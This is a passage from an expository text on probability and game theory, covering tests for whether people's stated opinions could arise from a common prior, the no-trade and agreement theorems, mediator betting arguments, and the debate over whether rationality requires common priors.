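Larger tables need a general test. Let S be any set of Ann's opinions and T any set of Ben's. Ann's *total* on S is the sum, over the opinions x in S, of x times the probability that she holds x. Ben's total on T is the same sum for him. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli and colleagues introduced what they call a quantitative version of Aumann's theorem:

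Ann's total on S − Ben's total on T ≤ P(X is in S and Y is not in T).

The same holds with Ann and Ben exchanged. The proof takes four steps:

1. When Ann holds x, A is true with probability x. So her total on S is the probability that A is true and X is in S.
2. Likewise, Ben's total on T is the probability that A is true and Y is in T.
3. Subtract. The cases where A is true, X is in S and Y is in T cancel. What remains is P(A, X in S, Y not in T) − P(A, X not in S, Y in T).
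4. The first of these probabilities is at most P(X in S, Y not in T), and the other is at least 0.

The proof also works if S and T are sets of cells rather than sets of opinions, and Aumann's theorem then follows. If C is a commonly known event, let S be Ann's cells in C and T be Ben's. S occurs exactly when T does, so the two totals are equal. If Ann's opinion is x throughout C and Ben's is y, then x × P(C) = y × P(C), so x = y.

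For the table of opposite certainties, let S be Ann's opinion 1 and T be Ben's opinion 0. Ann's total is 1/2 and Ben's is 0. Since S never occurs without T, the theorem says that a common prior would require 1/2 to be at most 0, which is impossible, so no common prior fits the table.

In the original die example, let S be Ann's 4/5 and T be Ben's 0. Ann's total is (5/6)(4/5) = 2/3 and Ben's is 0. The right-hand side is the probability that Ann is at 4/5 and Ben is not at 0, which is also 2/3, so the table just passes. Because the two sides are equal, step 4 must hold with equality, which means A must be true in every case where X is in S and Y is not in T. Someone who saw only the table could therefore conclude that A is certain whenever both people say 4/5.

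### Why passing the test is enough for two people

A table that satisfies these inequalities for every S and T is feasible. The statisticians Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera published this result in 1995, and Burdzy and Pitman derive an equivalent form from a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen. When each person has finitely many opinions, we can see why the result holds by treating the outcomes as water in a network of pipes.

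Each of Ann's opinions x supplies x × P(X = x), the probability that A is true and she holds x. Each of Ben's opinions y must receive y × P(Y = y), the probability that A is true and he holds y. The flow from x to y is the probability that A is true and both opinions occur together, so it can be at most P(X = x and Y = y). Filling in the outcomes is therefore a network flow problem, which is solved by sending all of the supply from Ann's opinions to Ben's in the required amounts.

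Water from a set S of taps must either enter a set T of drains, which can take in at most Ben's total on T, or flow through the pipes from S to other drains, which can carry at most P(X in S, Y not in T). If Ann's total on S exceeds the sum of these two limits, which is exactly a violation of the agreement inequality, some water cannot get through. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, a standard result about networks, such bottlenecks are the only possible obstacles. So if no S and T violate the inequality, the outcomes can be filled in. A helper who tells each person only their own number then produces the table.

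The network also reduces the number of checks, because each S needs to be tested only with the T that gives the tightest condition. That T contains each of Ben's opinions y for which y × P(Y = y) is less than P(X in S and Y = y). If both people state opinions in steps of ten points from 0% to 100%, there are 2,048 sets S to check, instead of about 4 million pairs of sets.

It is tempting to check only sets of the form "Ann above this, Ben below that". Arieli and colleagues show how this can go wrong, in an example equivalent to 40 tickets:

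| Ann's opinion | Ben's opinion | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.475 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.475 | 1 | 1 |

Ann's and Ben's opinions both average 1/2, and they pass every check with cut-offs. But let S contain Ann's opinions 0.225 and 0.75, leaving out her middle opinion of 0.475, and let T contain Ben's opinion 0.5. S and T always occur together, so under a common prior Ann's total over S should equal Ben's total over T. Ann's is 19.05/40 and Ben's is 19/40. The mismatch comes from the other two tickets. When one of them is drawn, it is common knowledge that Ann's opinion is 0.475, so Ben's opinions on those tickets should average 0.475, but they average 0.5.

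### The test as a trade

Suppose a contract pays a dollar if A is true. A mediator who sees both opinions offers to sell Ann a contract at price X whenever X is in S, and to buy one from Ben at price Y whenever Y is in T. Each person's offer depends only on their own opinion, so it gives them no new information, and their expected gain is zero. The mediator's average gain must therefore also be zero.

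From the table alone, the observer can work out the least the mediator could make. The mediator receives Ann's total on S and pays Ben's total on T. When X is in S and Y is not in T, the mediator must supply a contract without having bought one, at a cost of at most a dollar. So the average gain is at least

Ann's total on S − Ben's total on T − P(X in S and Y not in T).

If this is positive, the table is infeasible. Conversely, by the theorem for two people, every infeasible table gives the mediator a trade of this kind, though Ann and Ben may have to swap roles. Milgrom and Stokey asked whether traders would deal with one another, whereas here an outsider tries to profit from both.

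**Two possible opinions.** The test also proves the earlier limit on how seldom two people can agree if the prior is 1/2 and each always says r or 1 − r, with r above 1/2. If they say the same thing with probability c, both are at r with probability c/2. Take S to be Ann's r and T to be Ben's 1 − r. The inequality becomes

r/2 − (1 − r)/2 ≤ c/2, or c ≥ 2r − 1.

Every other choice of S and T gives an inequality that always holds, so the table is feasible if and only if c is at least 2r − 1.

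For example, if two analysts with a common prior always say 80 or 20 per cent, they must agree at least 60 per cent of the time. If they agree only 55 per cent of the time, the mediator receives 40 cents per question on average, pays 10 and loses at most 27.5, for a profit of at least 2.5 cents. The limit on large gaps does not rule out these opinions, because it allows the analysts to be 60 points apart on up to 57 per cent of questions, and they are that far apart on only 45 per cent.

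### Independent opinions and the uniform distribution

Two people's opinions about the same event can be independent of each other and each spread evenly from 0 to 1. In an example from 1991 by Gutmann and colleagues, restated here with spinners, Ann and Ben each spin a pointer that stops at a random number between 0 and 1. Each sees only their own number, and A is the event that the numbers add up to more than 1. If Ann's number is 0.7, the sum exceeds 1 when Ben's number is above 0.3, which has probability 0.7. So Ann's opinion always equals her number, and Ben's always equals his.

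Independent opinions can't spread further than this if both people's opinions have the same distribution and that distribution is symmetric around 1/2. Arieli and colleagues prove that a table of this kind is feasible exactly when each person's distribution is uniform or a blurred version of the uniform one, with groups of opinions replaced by their averages. For instance, if Ann learns only whether her pointer stopped above 1/2, her opinion becomes 3/4 or 1/4.

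A blurred version is feasible because the helper can blur each person's number separately, which keeps the opinions independent. To see that nothing wider is possible, let S be the top share u of Ann's opinions and T the bottom share u of Ben's. Suppose the top share averages t. By symmetry the bottom share averages 1 − t, so the inequality says

ut − u(1 − t) ≤ u(1 − u), or t ≤ 1 − u/2.

The uniform distribution reaches this limit for every u. The top half of Ann's opinions can average at most 75 per cent, and the top tenth at most 95 per cent. By a standard theorem, any distribution that stays within the limit for every u is a blurred uniform distribution.

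The uniform table only just passes, so small changes can make it infeasible. Suppose the pairs are spread evenly over the square, except that Ann and Ben are never both below 10 per cent or both above 90. This removes only 2 per cent of the square, but the mediator can now profit by selling to Ann when she is above 1/2 and buying from Ben when he is below 1/2. With average amounts multiplied by 98 for convenience, the mediator receives $36.55 from Ann, pays Ben $12.45 and loses at most $24 at settlement, which leaves at least 10 cents. Two otherwise independent forecasters with evenly spread opinions must therefore sometimes both be near 0 or both near 100 per cent.

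### Three or more people

For three people, checking every pair is not enough. The mediator now needs to be able to trade different amounts with each person. Let a₁(x₁) be the number of contracts that the mediator sells to the first person when that person's opinion is x₁, with a negative number meaning a purchase, and so on for the others. All trades take place at the person's own opinion. If A is true, the mediator owes the sum of the amounts, and if not, nothing. So the mediator's bill is at most the sum of the amounts, or 0 if the sum is negative. Arieli and colleagues proved that a table for n people is feasible if and only if, for every choice of amounts,

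average of [a₁(x₁)x₁ + … + aₙ(xₙ)xₙ] ≤ average of max(0, a₁(x₁) + … + aₙ(xₙ)).

With two people, setting Ann's amount to 1 on S and Ben's to −1 on T gives back the earlier test.

If three people's opinions are uniform and independent, every pair passes, since the spinners produce such a pair. Suppose the mediator sells one contract to anyone whose opinion is above 2/3, buys one from anyone whose opinion is below 1/3, and trades with no one else. Each person buys a third of the time, at an average price of 5/6, and sells a third of the time, at an average price of 1/6. The mediator therefore takes in an average of (1/3)(5/6 − 1/6) = 2/9 per person, or 6/9 in all.

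| Contracts sold minus contracts bought | Probability | Largest possible bill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/27 | $3 |
| 2 | 3/27 | $2 |
| 1 | 6/27 | $1 |
| 0 or fewer | 17/27 | $0 |

The largest possible bill averages 15/27, or 5/9, of a dollar. The mediator makes at least 1/9 of a dollar per round, so no information could give three people these opinions.

This trade also gives a tighter limit than the argument from variances, which showed that at most four people could independently hold opinions of 3/4 or 1/4 when the prior is 1/2. Let the mediator sell a contract to each person whose opinion is 3/4 and buy one from each person whose opinion is 1/4, at prices equal to their opinions. With four people, the mediator takes in a net $1 on average and pays out at most 75 cents on average, so four is impossible. With three people, both figures are 75 cents, and an example shows that three is possible.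 Each person tosses a coin and sees only that coin, and A is the event that most of the coins land heads. Someone who sees heads gives A probability 3/4, because A fails only if both of the other coins land tails.

It is less obvious that every infeasible table gives the mediator a profit. Morris proved this for finite tables. If a table is infeasible, then however we fill in the outcomes, somebody is miscalibrated, and a mediator who knew how we had filled them in could exploit that person. The mediator has to choose the trades without knowing the outcomes, but by the minimax theorem from game theory, some single plan of trades makes a profit however we fill them in.

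### More than two outcomes

Morris's argument also covers questions with any finite number of outcomes, such as which of five candidates will win. An opinion is then a list of probabilities, one for each candidate. The mediator may offer each person any bet on the outcome that has an expected value of zero under that person's stated probabilities. The table is feasible if and only if no plan of such bets gives the mediator a positive average profit when the outcome for each combination of opinions is the worst one for the mediator. With two outcomes, the only such bets are contracts bought or sold at the person's own probability, so the test reduces to the inequality for n people.

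*Common priors, Duality, and No-Trade* (Corrao and Morris, 2021) extends the test to continuous quantities and to records that also include what people believe about one another's beliefs. It also shows that, if p is below 1/2, an event with prior probability P(E) is common p-belief between two people with probability at least (P(E) − 2p)/(1 − 2p), whatever information they receive. An event with prior probability 95 per cent is therefore common 1/4-belief at least 90 per cent of the time. An earlier bound gave 87.5 per cent.

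People may also hold opinions about different events. In *A Belief-Based Characterization of Reduced-Form Auctions* (Lang, 2023), card players each estimate their own chance of winning, and exactly one of them wins. Here a test with sets works for any number of players. The players' average opinions must sum to 1. In addition, if we choose any set of opinions for each player and count opinions outside it as 0, the players' averages must sum to at most the probability that at least one player's opinion is in their set.

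Suppose exactly one of three players wins each hand, and each player thinks their chance of winning is 1/2 in half of the hands and 1/6 in the other half. If they share a common prior, each player must both hold the opinion 1/2 and win in a quarter of the hands. Only one player wins each hand, so these quarters don't overlap, and somebody must hold the opinion 1/2 in at least three quarters of the hands. The players therefore cannot all hold it in the same half of the hands. A common prior limits how closely opinions about competing events can align, just as it limits how strongly opinions about the same event can be opposed.

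### Testing an actual record

With more than a few opinions, it is easiest to give the problem to a computer as a *linear program*, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities:

1. For each combination of opinions that occurs, write down its share m of all cases.
2. Introduce an unknown q for each combination, the share of all cases in which that combination occurs and A is true. Each q must lie between 0 and m.
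3. For each person and each opinion x, require the q's of the combinations containing that opinion to add up to x times the share of cases in which the person holds it.
4. Ask the program for values of q. If there are none, the table is infeasible, and the program can return the mediator's profitable trades as proof.

Combinations that never occur need no unknowns, so the program stays manageable for several people as long as the record is not too long.

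The most common mistake is to forget that a real record is only a sample. Even a perfectly calibrated pair will usually fail step 3 by a little, because the observed frequencies differ slightly from the underlying probabilities. Searching for profitable trades and measuring their profit on the same cases will therefore almost always show some profit. A safer method is to search in a randomly chosen half of the record, then measure the mediator's guaranteed profit from the same trades in the other half. If that profit is large compared with its sampling error, it is evidence against the table.

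If the forecasters round to the nearest ten points, "30 per cent" may mean anything from 25 to 35, so each equation in step 3 should become a range.

As with the limit on large gaps, the observer can tell from a failing record that somebody is miscalibrated, but not who or why. Passing means only that some information could have produced the record. The observer could learn more about the priors if people also reported their beliefs about one another's information.

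### Extreme distributions

If the helper secretly tosses a coin to decide which of two feasible tables to follow, the resulting mixture is also feasible. Feasible tables that are not mixtures of other feasible tables are called *extreme*. For any continuous measure of disagreement, some extreme table attains the largest possible average, so a search for that maximum can be limited to extreme tables.

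For a single person with a given prior, an extreme table has at most two opinions. Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that with two people, each would also have at most two, making at most four pairs. Arieli and colleagues give a counterexample with infinitely many pairs. A is false in cases with probabilities 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, and true in cases with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Ann gives A probability 0 in the first false case. Ben cannot tell that case from the first true one, so he gives A probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/3) = 3/7. Ann cannot tell the first true case from the second false one, so she gives A probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/9) = 9/13 there, and the chain continues forever.

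Every outcome in this chain can be worked out from the opinions alone, starting from Ann's 0, as with the 56 cases. Cichomski and Osękowski proved that a table is extreme exactly when there is only one way to fill in its outcomes and no part of the filled-in table is feasible by itself, apart from a scaled-down copy of the whole. They also proved that the pairs of opinions in a finite extreme table always form a path that never loops back, in which neighbouring pairs share one person's opinion. Along the path, A is alternately certain to be true and certain to be false, except perhaps at the two ends.

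Kravchenko found that long paths are the best arrangements for some simple objectives, such as one that rewards the squared gap between two opinions and penalises the squared distance of their sum from twice the prior. By changing the size of the penalty, we can make the best path as long as we like. The eight tickets that gave the lowest covariance form a path of four pairs.

Arieli and colleagues also proved that the pairs in an extreme table cover no area in the square of possible opinions, so the uniform table is not extreme. This left open whether an extreme table could spread its probability so thinly that every pair has probability zero. Cichomski and Osękowski constructed one in *On the existence of extreme coherent distributions with no atoms* (2023). When A is true, Ann and Ben hold the same opinion. When A is false, Ben's opinion is twice Ann's until hers reaches the middle of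 the range, then falls to zero as hers rises further. It is still unknown whether a table of this kind can be the only best one for some objective.

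## Establishing whether a common prior exists, and whether to assume one

A record of forecasts about one event leaves out most of what the forecasters believe. Suppose we also know, for each person and each cell, the probabilities that person gives to all the states in it, but not where these beliefs came from. We want to know whether both people could have started from the same prior.

When there are finitely many states, a common prior exists if and only if no bet gives everyone a positive expected gain in every state. A bet here is any scheme of payments between the people that sums to zero in each state. The no-trade theorem shows that a common prior rules out such bets. The converse is that if no common prior exists, such a bet always exists. Morris proved a version of the converse in a 1991 thesis, and Yossi Feinberg found the result independently a few years later. Morris also credits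 a 1990 paper by Nau and McCardle, which contains the argument implicitly. That paper studies how people play a game if an outsider cannot profit by betting with them.

### Multiplying odds round a cycle

Take four states. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's are {2, 3} and {4, 1}. In each cell, the person gives probability 2/3 to the state listed first and 1/3 to the other.

A prior that produced Ann's beliefs must make state 1 twice as likely as 2, and 3 twice as likely as 4. To produce Ben's, it must make 2 twice as likely as 3, and 4 twice as likely as 1. Together, these ratios make state 1 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as likely as itself. This is possible only if state 1 has probability zero, but then all four states do, so no common prior exists.

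Now suppose Ben pays Ann a dollar in states 1 and 3, and she pays him a dollar in states 2 and 4. In each of her cells, Ann expects to gain 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a dollar. Ben expects the same gain in each of his. Both therefore want the bet in every state, and this is common knowledge.

The same calculation works for any finite table in which the cells join up into one set and everyone gives positive probability to every state they consider possible:

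1. Give one state the weight 1.
2. Move to another state in the same cell of either person, and multiply the weight by that person's odds on the new state against the old one.
3. Continue until every state has a weight.
4. Check that in every cell of every person the weights are in the same proportions as that person's probabilities. If they are, divide them by their total to get the common prior. If any cell fails, there is none.

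In the original die example, every state gets weight 1 and every cell passes, which gives back the fair die. Step 3 always succeeds, so stopping there would not show whether a common prior exists. In *How common are common priors?*, Hellman and Samet (2012) state the condition as a requirement that multiplying the odds along any two routes between the same states gives the same number. They also show that a table of this kind has at most one common prior.

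A cycle that fails the test can also be used to construct the bet. Suppose Ben pays Ann $1 in state 1. In {1, 2}, Ann expects to gain if she pays him less than $2 in state 2. In {2, 3}, Ben expects to gain if he pays her less than twice that amount in state 3. Continuing around the cycle to state 1, the only remaining requirement is that $1 be less than $16. If the odds had multiplied to exactly 1, the requirement would have been that $1 be less than $1, which is impossible.

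Hellman (2013), in *Countable spaces and common priors*, turned this into a complete method for finite tables. He starts with a bet on the cycle and adds the remaining states one at a time. Someone whose cell contains the new state already expects a gain in that cell, so they can pay the others a little in that state and still expect to gain. E.-Nagy and Pintér, in *Computing a Common Prior*, showed that a computer can find either a common prior or a bet in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

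In the four-state example the bet is on whether the state's number is odd. Ann always gives that probability 2/3 and Ben always gives it 1/3, so Aumann's theorem would also have shown that they have no common prior. But the theorem does not always reveal a missing prior. Suppose instead that Ann gives 0.9 to state 1 in her first cell and 0.3 to state 3 in her second, and Ben thinks the two states in each of his cells equally likely. The odds now multiply to 27/7, not 1, so there is still no common prior, but there is no event for which Ann's possible probabilities all lie above Ben's, or all below. Even so, they can make a bet that both expect to gain from. Ben pays Ann $2 in state 1 and $8 in state 3, and she pays him $10 in state 2 and $3 in state 4. Ann expects to gain 80 or 30 cents, depending on her cell, and Ben expects to gain $1 or 50 cents, depending on his.

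### Samet's proof

Samet (1998) gives a one-page proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*. The proof treats a probability distribution over the states as a point in space, with one coordinate for each state.

1. A prior that would produce Ann's beliefs is a weighted average of her beliefs in her separate cells, and the weights are the cells' prior probabilities. With two cells, her possible priors form the line segment between two points.
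2. Ben's possible priors form a set of the same kind. A common prior is a point in both.
3. If the sets have no point in common, a flat boundary fits between them, by a standard theorem about convex sets. A boundary of this sort amounts to a number for each state, such that the numbers' expected value is above some constant c for every one of Ann's priors and below c for every one of Ben's.
4. Subtract c from every number. The expected value is now positive for Ann and negative for Ben.
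5. Let Ben pay Ann these amounts. Her belief in each cell is itself one of her possible priors, so she expects a gain in every cell, and so does he.

In the four-state example, all of Ann's possible priors give the odd states a total probability of 2/3, and all of Ben's give them 1/3. The boundary between the two sets consists of the distributions that give the odd states 1/2.

Samet also extended the theorem about boundaries to any number of sets, because a group may have no common prior even when every two of its members could share one. Suppose there are three states. Ann cannot tell 1 from 2 and thinks 1 twice as likely. Ben cannot tell 2 from 3 and thinks 2 twice as likely, and Cal cannot tell 3 from 1 and thinks 3 twice as likely. Each knows the remaining state when it occurs. Any two of them could share a prior, but all three cannot, because state 1 would have to be eight times as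 likely as itself. The three can therefore make a bet from which each always expects to gain. In each state, the person who thinks it the more likely of two receives $10, the person who thinks it the less likely of two pays $12, and the person who knows the state receives $2.

Another of Samet's tests starts with Ann's expected value of some quantity, then takes Ben's expectation of hers, then Ann's expectation of that, and so on. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, the sequence settles on the same number whoever starts. In the four-state example, the sequence for "the number is odd" stays at 2/3 if Ann starts and at 1/3 if Ben does, so they have no common prior. Hellman's *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (2011) extends this test from finite tables to a class of infinite ones.

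### How rare are common priors?

Hellman and Samet kept the partitions fixed, varied the beliefs, and asked how often a common prior exists. The answer depends on the number of cells. If two people's cells connect all the states, their partitions have at most one more cell in total than there are states. When they have exactly that many, there are no cycles, and any beliefs fit a common prior. When they have fewer, almost no beliefs do. An arbitrarily small change to the beliefs can always rule out a common prior, and further changes, if small enough, will not restore one.

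In the four-state example, Ann and Ben have four cells and would need five to avoid a cycle. They have five if the helper also tells Ben, when the state is 4 or 1, which of the two it is. The prior probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 then fit both people's beliefs. In the die example they also have four cells but would need seven. They would lose their common prior if Ann, on hearing "not 6", gave the number 1 a probability of 0.21 and the number 2 a probability of 0.19, while Ben still thought the two equally likely.

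The result shows that a shared prior needs a cause, because shared priors are rare among conceivable beliefs. But people do not pick their beliefs at random. Everyone who learns about a fair die by looking at it will end up with the same prior.

A common prior is also hard to refute by questioning people. In the example of the box with five groups of tickets, Ann and Ben had a common prior, though they seemed to disagree openly. If two people's priors rule out the same states, no finite list of questions about what each thinks the other thinks can prove that the priors differ.

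### Priors that ignore some possibilities

Suppose it is common knowledge whether a die shows four or less. If it does, Ann and Ben both think the four numbers equally likely. If it shows 5 or 6, Ann thinks the two equally likely and Ben is sure of 5. By the definition used so far they have a common prior, which gives 1 to 4 a probability of 1/4 each and 5 and 6 a probability of zero. Yet once someone has announced that the number is 5 or 6, they are willing to bet on which it is.

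Hellman and Pintér distinguish three kinds of common prior for this reason, and match each to the bets it excludes.

| Kind of common prior | What must have positive probability | Bet that exists if there is no such prior |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior | Nothing in particular | Everyone expects a gain in every state |
| Universal | Every event that everyone is certain of whenever it happens | Everyone expects a gain throughout some such event |
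| Strong | Every cell of every person | Nobody ever expects a loss, and someone somewhere expects a gain |

Morris's theorem is about strong priors, and Samet's and Feinberg's are about plain ones. A universal prior can fail to be strong if someone is certain of a falsehood. Suppose there is a number from 1 to 4, and Ann hears "1", "2 or 3" or "4". Ben hears either "1 or 2", which makes him sure it is 1, or "3 or 4", which makes him sure it is 4. A prior that splits all its probability between 1 and 4 fits both people's beliefs, but it gives zero probability to Ann hearing "2 or 3". Ben would promise her a dollar if the number is 2 or 3, since he is sure he will never have to pay. A universal prior is the right kind to look for when judging a real disagreement, because a shared prior about some other situation doesn't help with the one that has arisen.

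### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, people with a common prior can all expect to gain from the same bet if the stakes have no limit. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Ann learns which of the groups {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, and so on contains the number of tosses, and Ben learns which of {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and so on contains it. Ben pays Ann $1 after one toss, she pays him $3 after two, he pays her $7 after three, and she pays him $15 after four. The payments continue to alternate, with each stake a dollar more than double the last. Whenever Ann or Ben is left with two possible numbers, that person expects to gain a third of a dollar. If Ann learns that there was one toss, she is certain to gain $1.

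Even when stakes are limited, the absence of a bet that both people always expect to gain from does not guarantee a common prior. Hellman proved that a common prior rules out such bets, and that if there is no such bet, there is at least an *improper* common prior, a set of weights in the right proportions whose total may be infinite. But an improper common prior does not rule out such bets. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, Ann's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, Ben's are {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on, and both always think the two states in a cell equally likely. All the weights are then equal, so their total is infinite and there is no proper common prior. If Ben pays Ann $1 in state 0, Ann pays Ben $1.50 in state 1, Ben pays Ann $1.75 in state 2, and so on, with payments always rising but staying below $2, both expect to gain in every state.

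If Ann's odds lean towards the lower number at certain points along the line, each lean forces the stakes to double, so no bet with limited stakes exists, even though there is still no common prior. Feinberg (2000) gave an example of this kind in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*. He also proved that the equivalence holds under a compactness condition, which, roughly, stops the states from running off to infinity. *Charges and Bets* restores the equivalence for any infinite space by admitting priors under which each whole number has probability zero and all of them together have probability 1.

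The strong kind of prior has a deeper problem. Hellman and Pintér (2026), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, describe two infinite cases in which people's beliefs fit exactly one shared prior, the same in both cases. Only one of these cases allows a bet from which nobody expects to lose and somebody expects to gain. Because no prior or set of priors can distinguish the two cases, they propose replacing the common prior with consistent beliefs as the basic notion.

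### Priors that are only close

Priors that differ very little can still produce the widest possible disagreement. Suppose Ann and Ben agree about everything to do with a machine, including its 0.2 per cent chance of failing, except that Ann is sure a failure would come from the fuse and Ben is sure it would come from the switch. If the machine then fails in front of them both, Ann's probability that the fuse caused the failure becomes 1 and Ben's becomes 0, and both probabilities are common knowledge.

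Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, therefore ignores the priors people actually started from. He looks among all the priors that would produce Ann's present beliefs, and all those that would produce Ben's, for the two that are closest together. The *prior distance* between Ann and Ben is the largest difference between the probabilities that these two priors give to any event. He proved two limits for people whose prior distance is δ:

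- If nobody can win or lose more than a dollar, no bet gives both an expected gain above δ dollars in every state.
- If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most δ.

In the four-state example, the closest pair of priors is (1/3, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6) for Ann and (1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/3) for Ben, so δ is 1/3. The example reaches both limits, because each person expects to gain a third of a dollar and their opinions about "odd" differ by 1/3. If the distance between priors is one in a billion, two people must put at least ten million dollars at risk for each to expect a gain of one cent.

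Hellman assumes that the cells join up into one set, so after a public announcement we have to recalculate the distance for the states that remain possible. In the machine example, the distance jumps from 0.002 to 1. As long as nothing new becomes common knowledge, private information can only reduce the distance. With two people, a common prior is certain to exist after enough occasions on which one of them learns something new. The number needed is at most the number of states plus one, minus the number of cells they began with. In the four-state example the limit is one, and Ben reached it when he learned whether the state was 4 or 1. The limit is less reassuring for a large table, where people may have learned most of what there is to know before they reach it.

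### Does rationality require a common prior?

John Harsanyi built the common prior assumption into the theory of games with private information in 1967 and 1968, and it became known as the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann defended it in 1987, arguing that two people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Most of the field already assumed a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* quotes Aumann's list of subjects that relied on the assumption, from auctions to insurance, and his remark that authors who pay "lip-service to the possibility of distinct priors" usually return to a common one in their theorems.

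Faruk Gul objected to the common prior assumption in 1998. In Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability, which economists use, a person's probabilities come from their own choices. The theory requires only that those choices be coherent, so two coherent people can assign different probabilities. Gul also asked what the assumption means when there was never a prior stage. Ann and Ben did not begin life in the same state of ignorance and then receive messages from a helper. If the prior is only a way to describe what they now believe about the world and each other, it is unclear what they are supposed to have shared.

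Aumann replied in the same year that the common prior assumption can be stated about the present alone. The no-bet criterion does this, since it refers only to current beliefs. This is a good answer to the question of what the assumption means, but it does not show that rational people must satisfy the criterion.

An outsider could run the odd-or-even bet between Ann and Ben and charge each of them 30 cents a round. Both would still expect to gain about 3 cents, but together they would lose 60 cents every time. This joint loss doesn't show that either of them is irrational. Philosophers and economists generally take a single person's willingness to accept a sure loss as proof of irrationality, but neither Ann nor Ben has accepted one, because each expects the other's losses to cover the outsider's fees. Hellman and Pintér use the sure-loss test to settle which distributions count as one person's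 priors. For several people they find no single answer, and conclude that the right notion of a common prior depends on the modeller's purpose.

The economist Robin Hanson has a better argument, based on where differing priors come from. Suppose two astronomers have the same evidence, and one gives probability 0.8 to the universe being infinite while the other gives it 0.4. They attribute the difference to temperament, and temperament to genes. The shuffling of their parents' genes had nothing to do with the size of the universe, and could just as easily have given each of them the other's prior. So an astronomer who learns which prior she got has learned nothing about the universe, and has no reason to trust 0.8 over 0.4. To go on disagreeing, she must believe that the process that formed her prior was specially connected with the truth. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson argues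 that whether disagreement can be rational depends on this assumption.

Hanson's argument does not fully settle whether the two astronomers must share a prior. To judge how her prior arose, the astronomer needs opinions about the origins of priors, and the other astronomer may have different ones. But the argument does show that two people cannot consistently hold different priors and also agree that the difference arose by an accident unconnected with the question. This restriction matters because many people explain their differences with political opponents in just this way.

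The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that even people who do share a prior may openly disagree. He lists four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. It must be common knowledge which prior the people share, that they update it by conditioning, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Weakening any one of these in a natural way allows counterexamples.

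The first assumption fails in this example. Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that Ben will pass an examination. Ann thinks that half of all students are sound judges, of whom 3/4 pass, and half are careless, of whom 1/4 pass. Sound students share her prior, but careless students have a different one, under which 3/4 of careless students pass. Ben knows which kind he is and says 3/4 either way, so Ann learns nothing from his opinion and stays at 1/2. If Ben is in fact sound, he and Ann have the same prior and their opinions are common knowledge, but the opinions differ.

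This case fails the cycle test. Ann gives a careless Ben odds of 1 to 3 and a careless Ben gives himself 3 to 1, so no single prior fits the whole table, and they could bet on the result at 60 cents. Aumann's theorem still holds, because it only covers tables that a single prior fits. But two people can have identical priors and still have a table that no single prior fits, and they cannot tell whether one does by examining their own priors. Lederman uses such examples to defend the view that any body of evidence supports only one fully rational opinion. Someone who holds that view must grant that rational people share a prior, but these examples let them do so without saying that every open disagreement involves a lapse in rationality.

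### Is it a useful assumption?

A modeller can assume a common prior without believing that rationality requires one. The assumption works like a control in an experiment, because if two people in the model start with the same prior, any later difference in their beliefs is due to information.

Economists also defend the common prior assumption because it constrains modellers. Hellman quotes Larry Samuelson's worry that differing priors have "sufficient freedom as to be capable of generating virtually any outcome". Hellman's limits partly answer this worry, since a modeller who states how far apart the priors are also limits the bets and the open disagreements. A modeller can also specify how the priors differ, as in the example of the farmer and the miller.

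In a 1995 review, Morris asked why economists let people's tastes differ so freely but not their probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both from the same choices. One answer is that experience brings probabilities together in a way that it doesn't bring tastes together. Suppose Ann judges a coin as if she had already seen 8 heads in 10 tosses, and Ben as if he had seen 2. After they both see 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, she gives heads a probability of 0.503 and he gives it 0.497. This works for coins, weather and insurance claims, provided that people agree on what the data have to do with the question, but it does little for a question that will arise only once.

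When two doctors interpret a test with published error rates for a common disease, they have a visible source for a shared prior, so the theorems apply to them nearly as stated. But when two analysts differ about whether a particular government will fall, the common prior is our own assumption. It may still help us work out what their private information could explain, but we cannot conclude from their open disagreement that either has reasoned badly.

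## Diagnosing observed disagreement: betting experiments, markets and opinions that move apart

People bet against each other, trade shares in large volumes and disagree openly for years. Each time, at least one premise of the agreement or no-trade theorems has failed. Laboratory experiments are a good place to start finding out which. An experimenter can tell every subject how the signals arise, which gives them a visible basis for a common prior, and can remove most reasons for trading other than private information.

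### Betting in the laboratory

Sonsino, Erev and Gilat published a test in 2002 with a game much like the box of 100 red and blue tickets. Each player learned only which group of states contained the true one, and one player's gain was the other's loss. Striking out cells over several rounds shows that nobody should bet. *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, by Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, reports that the subjects bet often and cut back only slowly. Ylva Søvik repeated the study in 2004 with higher stakes, and asked subjects to decide in advance what they would do after each possible message. Her subjects bet much less, and their choices fitted two to four steps of reasoning.

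Angrisani and colleagues ran an experiment that was more like a market, in seven versions, with 280 subjects, mainly undergraduates at University College London. An asset was worth the sum of two clues plus random noise. Subjects first spent 30 rounds learning to predict its value from the clues. They then traded for 30 rounds, during which each saw one clue and named a buying price and a selling price. A pair traded when one person's buying price exceeded the other's selling price. In some versions, both sides of a trade also received a five-pence bonus, which made trade worthwhile in itself.

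| Version | Pairs that traded, rounds 1–5 | Pairs that traded, rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Clues matter a lot, little noise | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| The same, with a bonus | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| Clues matter less, much noise | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| The same, with a bonus | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| Much noise, both people see both clues | 12.5% | 10.7% |
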